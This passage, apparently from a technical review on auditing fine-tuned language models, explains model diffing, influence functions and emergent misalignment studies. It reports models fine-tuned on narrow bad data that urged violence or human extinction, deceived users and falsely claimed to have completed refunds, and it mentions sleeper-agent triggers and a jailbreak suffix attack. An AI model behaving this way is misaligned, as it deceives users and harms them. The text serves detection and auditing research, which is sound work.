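A better check is the kind of placebo control that Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for. The auditor could have the developers fine-tune another copy of the reference model on the same number of chats from a retailer whose records she trusts. If the reassurance feature then rose from 2% to 4.5% on ordinary text, the 5% in the audited model would be close to the normal effect of this kind of narrow training. If it stayed at 2%, she would have to look for something specific to the audited model's training data.

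Even an expected trace may annoy customers who ask about the weather and hear about refunds. The developers could reduce the trace by mixing other text into the training data.

### Looking for side effects without the dataset

Auditors often have no access to the fine-tuning data, so they have only the left column to work with. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) designed a method for this situation in *Reviving Your MNEME*. They train a crosscoder on both models' activations over about 200 million tokens of general text or chatbot conversations. Each feature has one direction in the reference model and another in the fine-tuned model. They estimate how strongly each model uses the feature to determine whether fine-tuning amplified or suppressed it. A language model then describes the feature and assigns it to a broad category.

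The first test of the method, called MNEME, used three models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about weapons. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge, such as ordinary chemistry. MNEME's categories were 92% to 98% accurate in matching the subjects where the models' test scores had fallen, compared with 47% for random guessing.

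The results on emergent misalignment are harder to interpret. After a coding model was fine-tuned on insecure code, MNEME identified the academic subjects the model had become worse at with 92.2% accuracy, but it missed 37% of them. For harmful behaviour, the main results table gives 68.2% accuracy, although the introduction gives 50%. The table also lists 100% precision and 68.2% recall. Since 100% precision means there were no false positives, accuracy and recall can both be 68.2% only if every test case was positive. The test therefore can't show how often MNEME raises false alarms, and a method that declared every feature amplified would have scored 100%.

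False alarms are a concern with crosscoders. Bricken and colleagues found that a crosscoder comparison detected the sleeper agent's features but failed to separate them from many unrelated differences. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

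Without the fine-tuning text, the auditor also can't measure the interaction. General text is unlikely to contain a sleeper agent's trigger, so features that depend on the trigger may never fire. Kassem and colleagues checked for a related gap by running the fine-tuning data through their trained crosscoder. Of the features that the data activated most, only 40% closely matched the ones their method had identified from general text.

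In return, the auditor can examine a model whose developer won't share the data. She also can't wrongly dismiss a change just because its topic appears in the dataset. Because general text covers many subjects, she may notice damage in areas that the developers never thought to test.

It is less clear how much the method adds when she does know what the data is about. In one experiment, Kassem and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Training on such data can weaken a model's safeguards. MNEME scored 92.9%, while GPT-4o scored 94.1% by predicting likely effects from the type of fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o already had information about this side effect. On the harmful behaviour caused by training on insecure code, GPT-4o scored 27.9% and MNEME scored 68.2%. These scores, too, leave out false alarms, but they suggest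 that a comparison on general text is most useful when nobody would guess the side effect from the data.

An auditor with the dataset can still run this kind of comparison. Ideally, a colleague who hasn't seen the chats would run it and list the changes that look worrying before anyone consults the inventory. If that list includes a feature for false reassurance, the auditor can't drop it just because the chats are full of reassuring language.

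## Tracing a changed feature to particular training examples

If the false-reassurance feature stays on the list, the auditor will want to know which of the 100,000 chats made it rise. The surest way to find out would be to retrain the model without each chat in turn and measure the feature each time, which would take 100,000 training runs. Data attribution methods estimate the results of those runs from a single trained model and its dataset. If the estimates are good, she can read the few hundred chats that affected the feature most.

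### Influence functions

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples. The loss L(z, θ) is low when the model gives the response in example z a high probability. To find the influence of z, imagine giving it a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. (A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast a quantity changes as that weight increases.) Kowal and colleagues differentiate this condition with respect to ε, which gives

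H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0

The weights therefore move at the rate dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z). If φ is some measure of the model's behaviour, the chain rule gives the influence of z on φ:

I(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights, and ∇φ is the direction in which φ rises fastest. If the two point in roughly the same direction, training on z tends to raise φ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the push in sharply curved directions, where moving far would make the model much worse on the other examples, and lets the weights move further in flat ones.

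Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it should change φ by about −I(z)/n. With 100,000 chats, each one usually has a tiny effect, and the auditor will care more about the combined effect of a group.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which isn't true of neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, notes that for such models influence functions instead approximate the proximal Bregman response. This is roughly how the finished model would change if we adjusted how much z counts in the loss while keeping the model close to its current weights and predictions. Retraining from the start could give a different result, so researchers still need to check influence scores against real training runs.

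The Hessian is also far too large to compute, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. The usual solution is eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which approximates each layer's curvature separately using two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one with a trillion. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along the axes that these matrices define, which corrects some of the error. Kowal and colleagues estimated the matrices from 5,000 training examples and added a small constant to the curvature to keep the inverse from becoming too large in nearly flat directions.

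A cheaper option is to ignore the Hessian and measure only whether the two directions agree:

cosine = −∇φ · ∇L(z) / (‖∇φ‖ ‖∇L(z)‖)

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, and φ is the strength of a feature for claiming that a refund is on its way. Its gradient ∇φ is (3, 4). The loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, so H is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1. The table shows three invented chats and the push each gives to the weights.

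| Chat | Push, −∇L(z) | Dot product with ∇φ | Cosine | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent claims the refund is on its way | (1, 1) | 7 | 0.99 | 4.75 |
| B: agent explains the returns policy at length | (8, −1) | 20 | 0.50 | 2 |
| C: agent admits that nobody has issued the refund | (1, −2) | −5 | −0.45 | −7.25 |

For chat A, the dot product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7. The lengths of the two vectors are 5 and √2, so the cosine is 7/7.07 ≈ 0.99. For the influence, the auditor divides each part of the push by the curvature before taking the dot product, which gives 3 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/1 = 4.75.

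The plain dot product ranks chat B first only because B's gradient is so large. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* normalises its scores to stop examples with large gradients from dominating. The cosine ranks chat A first. The influence does too, because most of B's push is along the steep first weight. Chat C scores negative on every measure, so deleting it should make the feature stronger.

The cosine and the influence can rank examples differently. If the second weight were the steep one, B would have an influence of 23 and A an influence of 4, but A would still have the higher cosine. Whether the cosine is good enough therefore depends on the model and the data.

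### Using a feature as the target

In the standard version, φ is the model's loss on one output, such as a reply that falsely promises a refund. But a reply contains much more than the behaviour of interest. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned Qwen model advised a user on violent revenge and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. When they grouped the training examples by the SAE features active in them, influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

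Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the output with a direction in the model's activations:

φ = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for text x, and v can be a persona vector or the direction of an SAE feature. The rest of the formula stays the same. When the target was a persona vector for "evil", the top groups for the revenge answer were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of their influence came from the deliberately bad half of the data.

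To use this on the retailer's model, the auditor would take the direction of the false-reassurance feature, collect the model's replies in which the feature is most active, and average the gradient over them. She could then rank the chats for that feature, regardless of how the replies are worded.

In Kowal and colleagues' removal tests, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on the "evil" trait for all four datasets. It also helped uncover an effect hidden by training on the whole dataset. A Qwen model trained on all the secure and insecure code scored only about 1 out of 100 for evil, but training on just the examples Concept Influence ranked as most influential raised the score about tenfold.

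The method isn't always the best. For sycophancy, the projection difference, which compares each training response with the model's own, did better on two of the four datasets. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its score for handling conversations from 38 to 67. The simplest method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the persona vector, worked best here. A model trained on the 5% of data that this method ranked safest also scored 67 on conversation, with an evil score of 0.8.

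Concept Influence is also slow. It took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. At that speed, the retailer's chats would take about 33 hours, compared with four for the projection difference. An auditor with dozens of suspicious features would probably use a faster method first and then run Concept Influence only on the features that worry her most.

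These results mostly concern persona vectors. Kowal and colleagues used features from a model diff only in their small story-writing model, where the hidden behaviour had an obvious trigger. There is much less evidence on how well the method works for an ordinary SAE feature that has risen by a few points.

### Removing influential bad advice

Any attribution method will rank the training examples, even if no particular examples caused the change. Testing whether a ranking reflects what caused the change requires removing the top examples and comparing the result with removing the same number at random. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment.

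The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions on other matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and collected ten answers to each. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 9, and they counted anything below 3 as misaligned. Fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from under 5% to about 45%.

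They used good and bad answers together as the target, weighting each by how far its grade was from the average for that question. This cancels out whatever all the answers share, such as being in English. They then removed a fifth of the training data in several ways and retrained 12 times for each way.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
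| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. It correctly labelled all of the advice as harmful, but its ratings of how harmful each example was only weakly predicted the effect of removing that example.

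The influence scores contain information, since removing examples at random had almost no effect. But removing the most influential fifth still left 40% of answers misaligned, so those examples are not the only cause. A model trained only on the least influential examples, which contain the mildest bad advice, also becomes misaligned, though less so. Removing them from the full dataset raised the misalignment rate, apparently because they hold it down when mixed with worse examples.

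The scores also distinguished examples in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment mostly increased with the group's influence. It was about 20 percentage points higher for the top group than for randomly chosen examples, and about 20 points lower for the bottom group. In most of these tests, the plain gradient cosine was almost as good as EK-FAC.

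The researchers computed the scores from the same questions they used to test the models. Scores computed from only half of those questions worked about as well on the full set, so their success doesn't seem to depend entirely on reusing the test questions.

In another experiment, half of the advice was good, which made WildGuard's task easier. It separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, even though EK-FAC's fifth contained fewer bad examples. A classifier can therefore be excellent at recognising bad content but mediocre at identifying which examples change the model.

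It is unclear why some examples were more influential than others. One of the top ten tells a customer-service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have been an undercover intelligence agent. One of the bottom ten recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. The influence scores correlated moderately with how wrong and overconfident the advice was. But when the researchers had a language model rate the examples on these and three other qualities, selecting data by the ratings had a weaker effect than selecting it by influence.

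Part of the explanation may be that influential examples teach the task better. Training on the least influential fifth of the examples reduced bad advice in the original subject too, from about 95% of answers to just under 80%.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a similar gap between influence and content in small models trained from scratch. They used controlled splits of the data to test whether influential examples were relevant to a grammatical pattern or a fact. On average they were, but some didn't contain the pattern or fact. The auditor may therefore find chats near the top of her ranking that contain no false reassurance, and she can't assume those are mistakes.

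### Different models, different examples

The auditor should compute the scores on the model she is auditing. When Paulo and colleagues ranked the same advice using different models, the rankings often disagreed. For advice about cars, most correlations between models were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education some were negative, but two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Removing examples from OLMo's training data worked best with OLMo's own scores, though scores from other models usually helped a little.

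Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found that the scores can also depend on whether fine-tuning has already happened. They compared the gradients of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code with those of harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The table gives the AUROC for using this gradient similarity to tell the insecure examples from the secure ones.

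| Model | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

In Mistral, the connection between insecure code and harmful answers is strong after fine-tuning, but the score before fine-tuning is slightly worse than chance. In Qwen, the connection is weak both before and after. An auditor who ran this test on the reference model would have had little warning of the harmful answers. Running it on the fine-tuned Mistral model would trace those answers to the insecure code quite well, but wouldn't show that the same method could have predicted them.

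Some effects are easier to detect in advance. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model, without special fine-tuning, to score all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's supervised data against a set of unsafe responses. They used only the network's last four blocks and compressed each gradient, which cut the job to about an hour on eight high-end processors. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained models from three families on the rest. An attack that appends an optimised string to harmful requests succeeded less often on all three. For a larger Qwen model, its success rate fell from 47.7% to 37%, while removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe left it at 47.3%.

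The researchers suggest that a general loss of safety is more directly connected to the data than emergent misalignment is, which might explain why scores from an ordinary model worked here.

The examples they removed would puzzle a human reader. In one maths source, they disproportionately involved a Python program that had crashed. Another removed example was a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. Its gradient may resemble those of the unsafe responses partly because the requests are similar. So the auditor still needs to check whether a high score reflects the behaviour or just the subject.

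### From a behaviour to a chunk of data

A ranking of examples doesn't show what the examples have in common. Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF that looks for the shared pattern directly, without gradients. They designed it to trace the accidental associations that models learn from mixed datasets, a problem they call chunky post-training. One such association is Tülu 3's link between formal wording and code.

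A companion tool, SURF, first finds the failures. It combines up to five attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", into a test prompt, and a language model scores the response for a chosen fault. Over several rounds, SURF uses attributes from the worst cases in more of the new prompts. Because this steers the prompts towards failures, the failure rate among the final prompts is a poor guide to how often users would see one.

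In one failure they describe, Claude Haiku 4.5 is asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. In 20 attempts at each question, the model always rejected "Is 2+5=7?" and never rejected "Isn't 2+5=7?". The model can do the addition, so something in the phrasing seems to trigger a habit of contradicting the user.

TURF needs the training data, so the researchers turned to Tülu 3, which has a similar habit. Starting from a faulty response, the tool works as follows:

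1. One language model lists ten attributes of the response without being told what is wrong with it. Another picks the ones most responsible for the fault.
2. The tool finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. It looks at the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each type of prompt attribute occurs.
4. It matches the faulty prompt's own attributes to these types. The one with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

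In the first step, the model that lists the attributes isn't told what the fault is, because otherwise it tends to give unhelpful descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".

The suspected trigger for Tülu 3's unwanted code was formal wording, which had 831 hits out of 1,000. The suspected trigger for its claims that Ai2 made other companies' models was a question about who created a model, which had only 212. The smaller count is more striking because prompts about identity make up only 0.02% of the data but 21% of the 1,000. An auditor using TURF should compare these two shares every time, since an attribute that is common throughout the dataset will get many hits for almost any fault.

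Tülu 3's habit of contradicting users comes from CoCoNot, a source of roughly 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back on false assumptions. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to respond this way to the form of the question, so if asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly denies that he did.

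Murray and colleagues then changed the data and retrained. Using fewer of the 250 examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also made the model less likely to deny true claims, although those prompts don't use the invention format. The 250 examples seem to supply the trigger, while thousands of others help make the model more likely to contradict claims in general. An auditor who removed only the examples matching the trigger would have missed part of the cause.

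These experiments are stronger evidence than the hit counts, which only show that two things occur together. Adding the correct answers is also useful to a developer who wants to keep the original lesson.

### Features and examples side by side

Ciaperoni and colleagues combined a feature comparison with attribution in a medical case. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B on bad medical advice and tested it before and after on 93 prompts describing urgent problems. The model recommended urgent care for 29.0% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 10.8% after.

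They also trained a placebo model on correct medical advice with the same settings, and its rate didn't change significantly. Both datasets are about medicine, so the topic can't explain the decline. An auditor who dismissed the decline because "the data is medical" would have made a false discount.

The researchers trained an SAE on activations from both versions of the model and labelled the features whose activity changed most. Features for confusion and mood symptoms became less active, as did one for acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures. Features for diet and for poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury became more active. The researchers would have missed the declines if they had looked only at the fine-tuned model, because none of the eight features that declined were among its 20 most active.

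It would be hard to tell from this list alone what happened. The model was recommending urgent care much less often, but a rise in a feature for overdoses and traumatic injuries might suggest that it had become more alert to emergencies.

The researchers took one harmful reply, which told the user to relax and see whether the symptoms persisted, and ranked the training examples by gradient cosine. The top example described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, which can be signs of a heart attack. Its response attributed them to anxiety or muscle strain and advised waiting. Most of the other examples in the top ten also recommended delaying care for urgent problems.

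A simple search for similar text also found a relevant example, in which someone with chest pressure and lightheadedness was told to wait a few more days. When the harmful behaviour is this visible in the data, an auditor may not need gradients to find it. The gradient adds evidence that training on the example makes the model more likely to give the reply, but removing the examples and retraining would test this better.

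The attribution also started from a reply, while the SAE comparison started from features, so the calculation doesn't link the overdose feature to the heart-attack example. The auditor could make that link by using the feature's direction as the attribution target, as in Concept Influence.

The researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the reference model's at the layer where the two models differed most before the final outputs. Urgent-care recommendations rose from 10.8% to 22.6%. This shows that the layer carries much of the harmful change, but not which features or examples were responsible.

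A second experiment shows how easily an auditor could blame the wrong data. Adding the phrase "but it's probably something serious" to the prompts made the original Llama 3.1 8B recommend urgent care more often, but the phrase had almost no effect after the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice. It also had no significant effect on a placebo model trained on creative writing, and the two fine-tuned models didn't differ significantly in how they responded to it. The lost sensitivity may therefore be a general result of fine-tuning rather than something the model learned from the bad advice, but an attribution method would still have listed medical examples as the cause.

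### When honest examples cause a harmful change

Suppose the auditor examines the most suspicious feature in the retailer's model, which fires when the model claims to have completed an action. She forecast that the share of responses where it fires would rise by one percentage point, but it rose by eight, to 10%. About 3,000 of the training chats contain such a claim. The only false ones are 60 promises about refunds, which she expects to find at the top of the ranking.

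Nearly all of the top 1,000 chats are honest ones in which the agent issued a refund and said so. When she removes these chats and retrains, the feature fires in 4% of responses. The rate stays at 10% if she removes 1,000 random chats or the 60 false promises instead.

She now has good evidence that the honest chats are responsible, but this doesn't make the change harmless. A human agent who writes "I've refunded your order" can issue the refund, but the same sentence is false when it comes from a model with no access to the payment system. Tülu 3 similarly learned to use a Python library from examples where the program really ran, and then invented the results.

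The list of chats doesn't show that the change was foreseeable either. Her forecast missed most of it, even though the connection looks obvious once she has read the chats. She could test this by mixing the 1,000 chats with ordinary ones and asking a reader who doesn't know the result to predict what training on them would do. Unless the reader mentions false claims about completed actions, she has no grounds for treating the rise as expected. If the reader does mention them, the developers could have seen the problem coming, but customers will still be waiting for refunds that nobody has issued.

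## When narrow data produces broad harm

The retailer's model learned from refund chats to make false claims about refunds, but fine-tuning can also cause harm on subjects that the training data never mentions. Comparing topics is much less useful in those cases, and researchers disagree about whether the data predicts the harm at all.

### Insecure code and its controls

In the best-known case, described in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity.

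Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance, so the choice of questions changes the headline figure by a factor of about three.

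In the most informative control, the code was still vulnerable, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the flaws imply about the assistant, since a helpful assistant might write insecure code for a teacher but wouldn't secretly give it to someone who wanted a working program.

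A second control keeps the questions and corrects the answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this for code and eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote 6,000 questions per subject, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and training on correct answers didn't. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to catch by skimming the data, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones.

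The effect of insecure code varies a lot between models. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on the plain and educational versions of the code, and the educational version produced at least as many misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) as the plain one (1.8% to 5.2%). Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on insecure code and found an average misaligned answer rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions.

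But those eight questions can miss a lot. Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, on 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, they report

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that training used up. For insecure code, Δ for discrimination averaged 0.18. A model that had discriminated in 20% of its answers would reach that figure by doing so in about 34%. Training on wrong answers to maths problems also scored 0.00 on the usual questions, while Δ for deception was 0.31.

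### Outdated bird names

Narrow data can change a model broadly even if every example is harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names. The model took on a nineteenth-century persona, even on subjects other than birds.

An auditor's verdict on this model would depend on how she had described the data. If her inventory said "names of birds", a rise in features for nineteenth-century prose would look unexplained, and she would investigate. If it said "nineteenth-century bird names", the same rise would match the inventory, and she might set it aside. The second description is more accurate, but it makes her more likely to dismiss the change wrongly. The old names explain why the model learned about the period, but they don't make it acceptable for the model to answer a medical question with the beliefs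 of the time.

### Running the check on insecure code

Suppose an auditor has GPT-4o, a copy of it fine-tuned on insecure code, and the fine-tuning dataset. She writes her inventory before looking at the diff. The first three features below are guesses about what the diff would contain, and the last two are ones Wang and colleagues found.

| Feature that rises | Match in the dataset | Result of the check |
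|---|---|---|
| Python syntax | Every response | Set aside |
| Answering with code alone | Most responses | Set aside |
| Security flaws | Most responses | Set aside, perhaps wrongly |
| Toxic speech by dubious characters | None | Flagged |
| Sarcasm in fiction | None | Flagged |

On the training prompts, Python features might hardly rise, because GPT-4o would have answered in Python anyway. They could still rise on unrelated questions, because models trained on insecure code sometimes answer those with code too. Narrow training usually leaves such traces, so she can reasonably set them aside.

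The check does well on the last two features. Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after training. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered. Ten features had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

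An auditor could find this feature without the test questions. When the researchers ran the comparison on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most. An auditor's list of what the Python code contains wouldn't include toxic personas or sarcasm, so the auditor would have flagged the right features.

The security-flaw feature is harder to judge. It would match the educational dataset as well as the original one, since both contain the same flaws, but only the original made GPT-4o broadly harmful. Matching the training data is therefore no evidence that the model is safe. If the feature also contributed to harmful answers outside coding, it would be a mistake to discount it.

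Models trained on bad advice provide direct evidence that a feature can match the training data and still be harmful. Of the ten features with the most influence over misalignment, one responds to satirical bad advice that encourages reckless schemes, and another responds to understatement. An auditor who read a dataset of bad health advice would find bad advice throughout and probably some answers that played down serious symptoms, so she would dismiss both features because they match the data. The understatement feature was especially active in models trained on subtly wrong advice.

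She could avoid this mistake by comparing the model with a matched control instead of relying on her own sense of what matches. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers in the same subject, then subtracted each feature's average activation in the second copy from its average in the first. Changes that come from the subject largely cancel out, but a bad-advice feature stays on the list because good answers don't raise it.

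The researchers did this subtraction for medicine, law and security in four open models. Even then, most of the 200 features that rose furthest had no apparent connection to alignment, and many responded to single tokens or to the structure of a conversation. They read the descriptions and picked 126 promising features across the four models. Steering with 25 of these made a well-behaved model misaligned. How far a feature had risen did not predict how much harm it caused. An auditor can therefore rank features by their residuals to find places to look, but the most dangerous feature may be far down the list.

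The amount of bad data also matters. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the models still scored zero for misalignment, so the feature was a useful early warning in this experiment. It may be less useful for the retailer, since only 0.06% of the chats contain false promises about refunds.

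### Whether the harm comes from a persona

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of harm to what the model learned before fine-tuning. During pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text, the model learns to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers tends to strengthen a malicious persona, because a stronger one makes those answers more probable. The persona also affects what the model writes about other subjects.

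This leaves open why the model doesn't just learn to write bad code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that models can learn only the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow data just as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

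Nadaf tested whether a suitable persona exists before fine-tuning. For each of four subjects, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same responses twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the differences in activations reflected the speaker's description. Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions per subject. The sets of directions for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, where identical sets score 1 and random sets would score about 0.0008.

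Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The rate of misaligned answers was 27.7% without the intervention, 0.0% with it, and 27.5% when random directions were removed instead. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, which is strong evidence that they can cause the harm. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the general disposition is separable from the narrow one.

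If a shared persona is responsible, different harmful datasets should change a model in similar ways, and several results agree with this. Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found similar weight changes across harmful datasets in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*. In an earlier paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models and found that the cosine similarities between the directions were mostly above 0.8.

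Some persona-based explanations hold that the model has adopted a bad persona. Costa and Vicente (2026) instead propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. In a diff, a strengthened bad persona should raise particular features, while a general collapse might appear as a loss of contrast between many features.

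### Predicting where the harm will appear

Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is nevertheless predictable from the reference model. Their measure starts from the average activation μ over all the training prompts. For a new prompt q with activation h(q), the distance is

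d(q) = 1 − cos(h(q), μ)

Both activations come from the same layer of the reference model, at the last token of the prompt. The distance is small when the model represents a prompt similarly to the training prompts.

The researchers collected 822 prompts that could be answered harmfully from a site where people chat with language models. They computed each prompt's distance from the training data, fine-tuned the models on harmful data, and had another model score the answers for evil. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73. Before the harmful training it was only −0.07, so the prompts near the training data weren't simply ones that the models had always answered badly.

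The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works. It describes groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, and averaging over a group removes much of the noise in single prompts. The researchers also report the layer that worked best in each case, although many other layers worked too. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, prompts near the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Some of the prompts nearest to a set of bad medical advice may themselves ask for medical advice, and the model was trained to give harmful answers to those.

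A more basic limit is that d(q) depends only on the prompts. Replacing every bad answer in the medical dataset with a good one would leave μ and every distance unchanged, yet Wang and colleagues found that good answers cause no broad misalignment. So the distance can help predict where harm will appear once someone knows that the data is harmful, but it can't show whether the data is harmful. The experts' failure and the distance measure's success are compatible because they concern different questions.

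Other work supports the narrower claim. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards. An auditor can use this to choose what to test. If she already suspects the retailer's data, she can take a large pool of ordinary questions, compute their distances from the customers' messages and test the nearest first.

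She shouldn't rely on the distance to compare different wordings of one question. Li and colleagues rephrased the eight standard questions or added random tokens to the end, which sometimes changed the answers considerably. The distance hardly predicted these changes, with average correlations between −0.23 and +0.07. A direction fitted to the misaligned model's scores did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting it requires the fine-tuned model's answers, so an auditor couldn't use it to forecast changes before training.

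Forecasting whether harm will occur at all is harder. The best method for reading datasets, described earlier, does this with moderate success. Nadaf instead measured how far the first training step would push the model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed harder than the educational version on 69% of the groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they had in common. When the measure was adjusted for the size of the step, ordinary chat data pushed harder than insecure code. The test can therefore detect a difference between two nearly identical datasets, but an auditor who used it to screen unfamiliar data would flag harmless conversations.

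### The same content in a different format

Li and colleagues also rewrote datasets in new formats. In one original dataset, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on unpopular tastes like this can also cause misalignment. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a Python function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. The researchers similarly rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice.

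Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, and data in the form of advice caused more misalignment than code did. An auditor should therefore consider format when judging how far a harmful lesson is likely to spread, even though format features look like the safest to ignore.

This result may mean that putting bad advice into code teaches the model less harm, or that it teaches harm that appears mainly when the user asks for code. The standard test questions are ordinary chat, so they would miss much of the harm that appears mainly in code. When the training data has an unusual format, an auditor should also test the model in that format.

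The format also affects whether models share a misalignment direction. Li and colleagues compared directions from models trained on different data:

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
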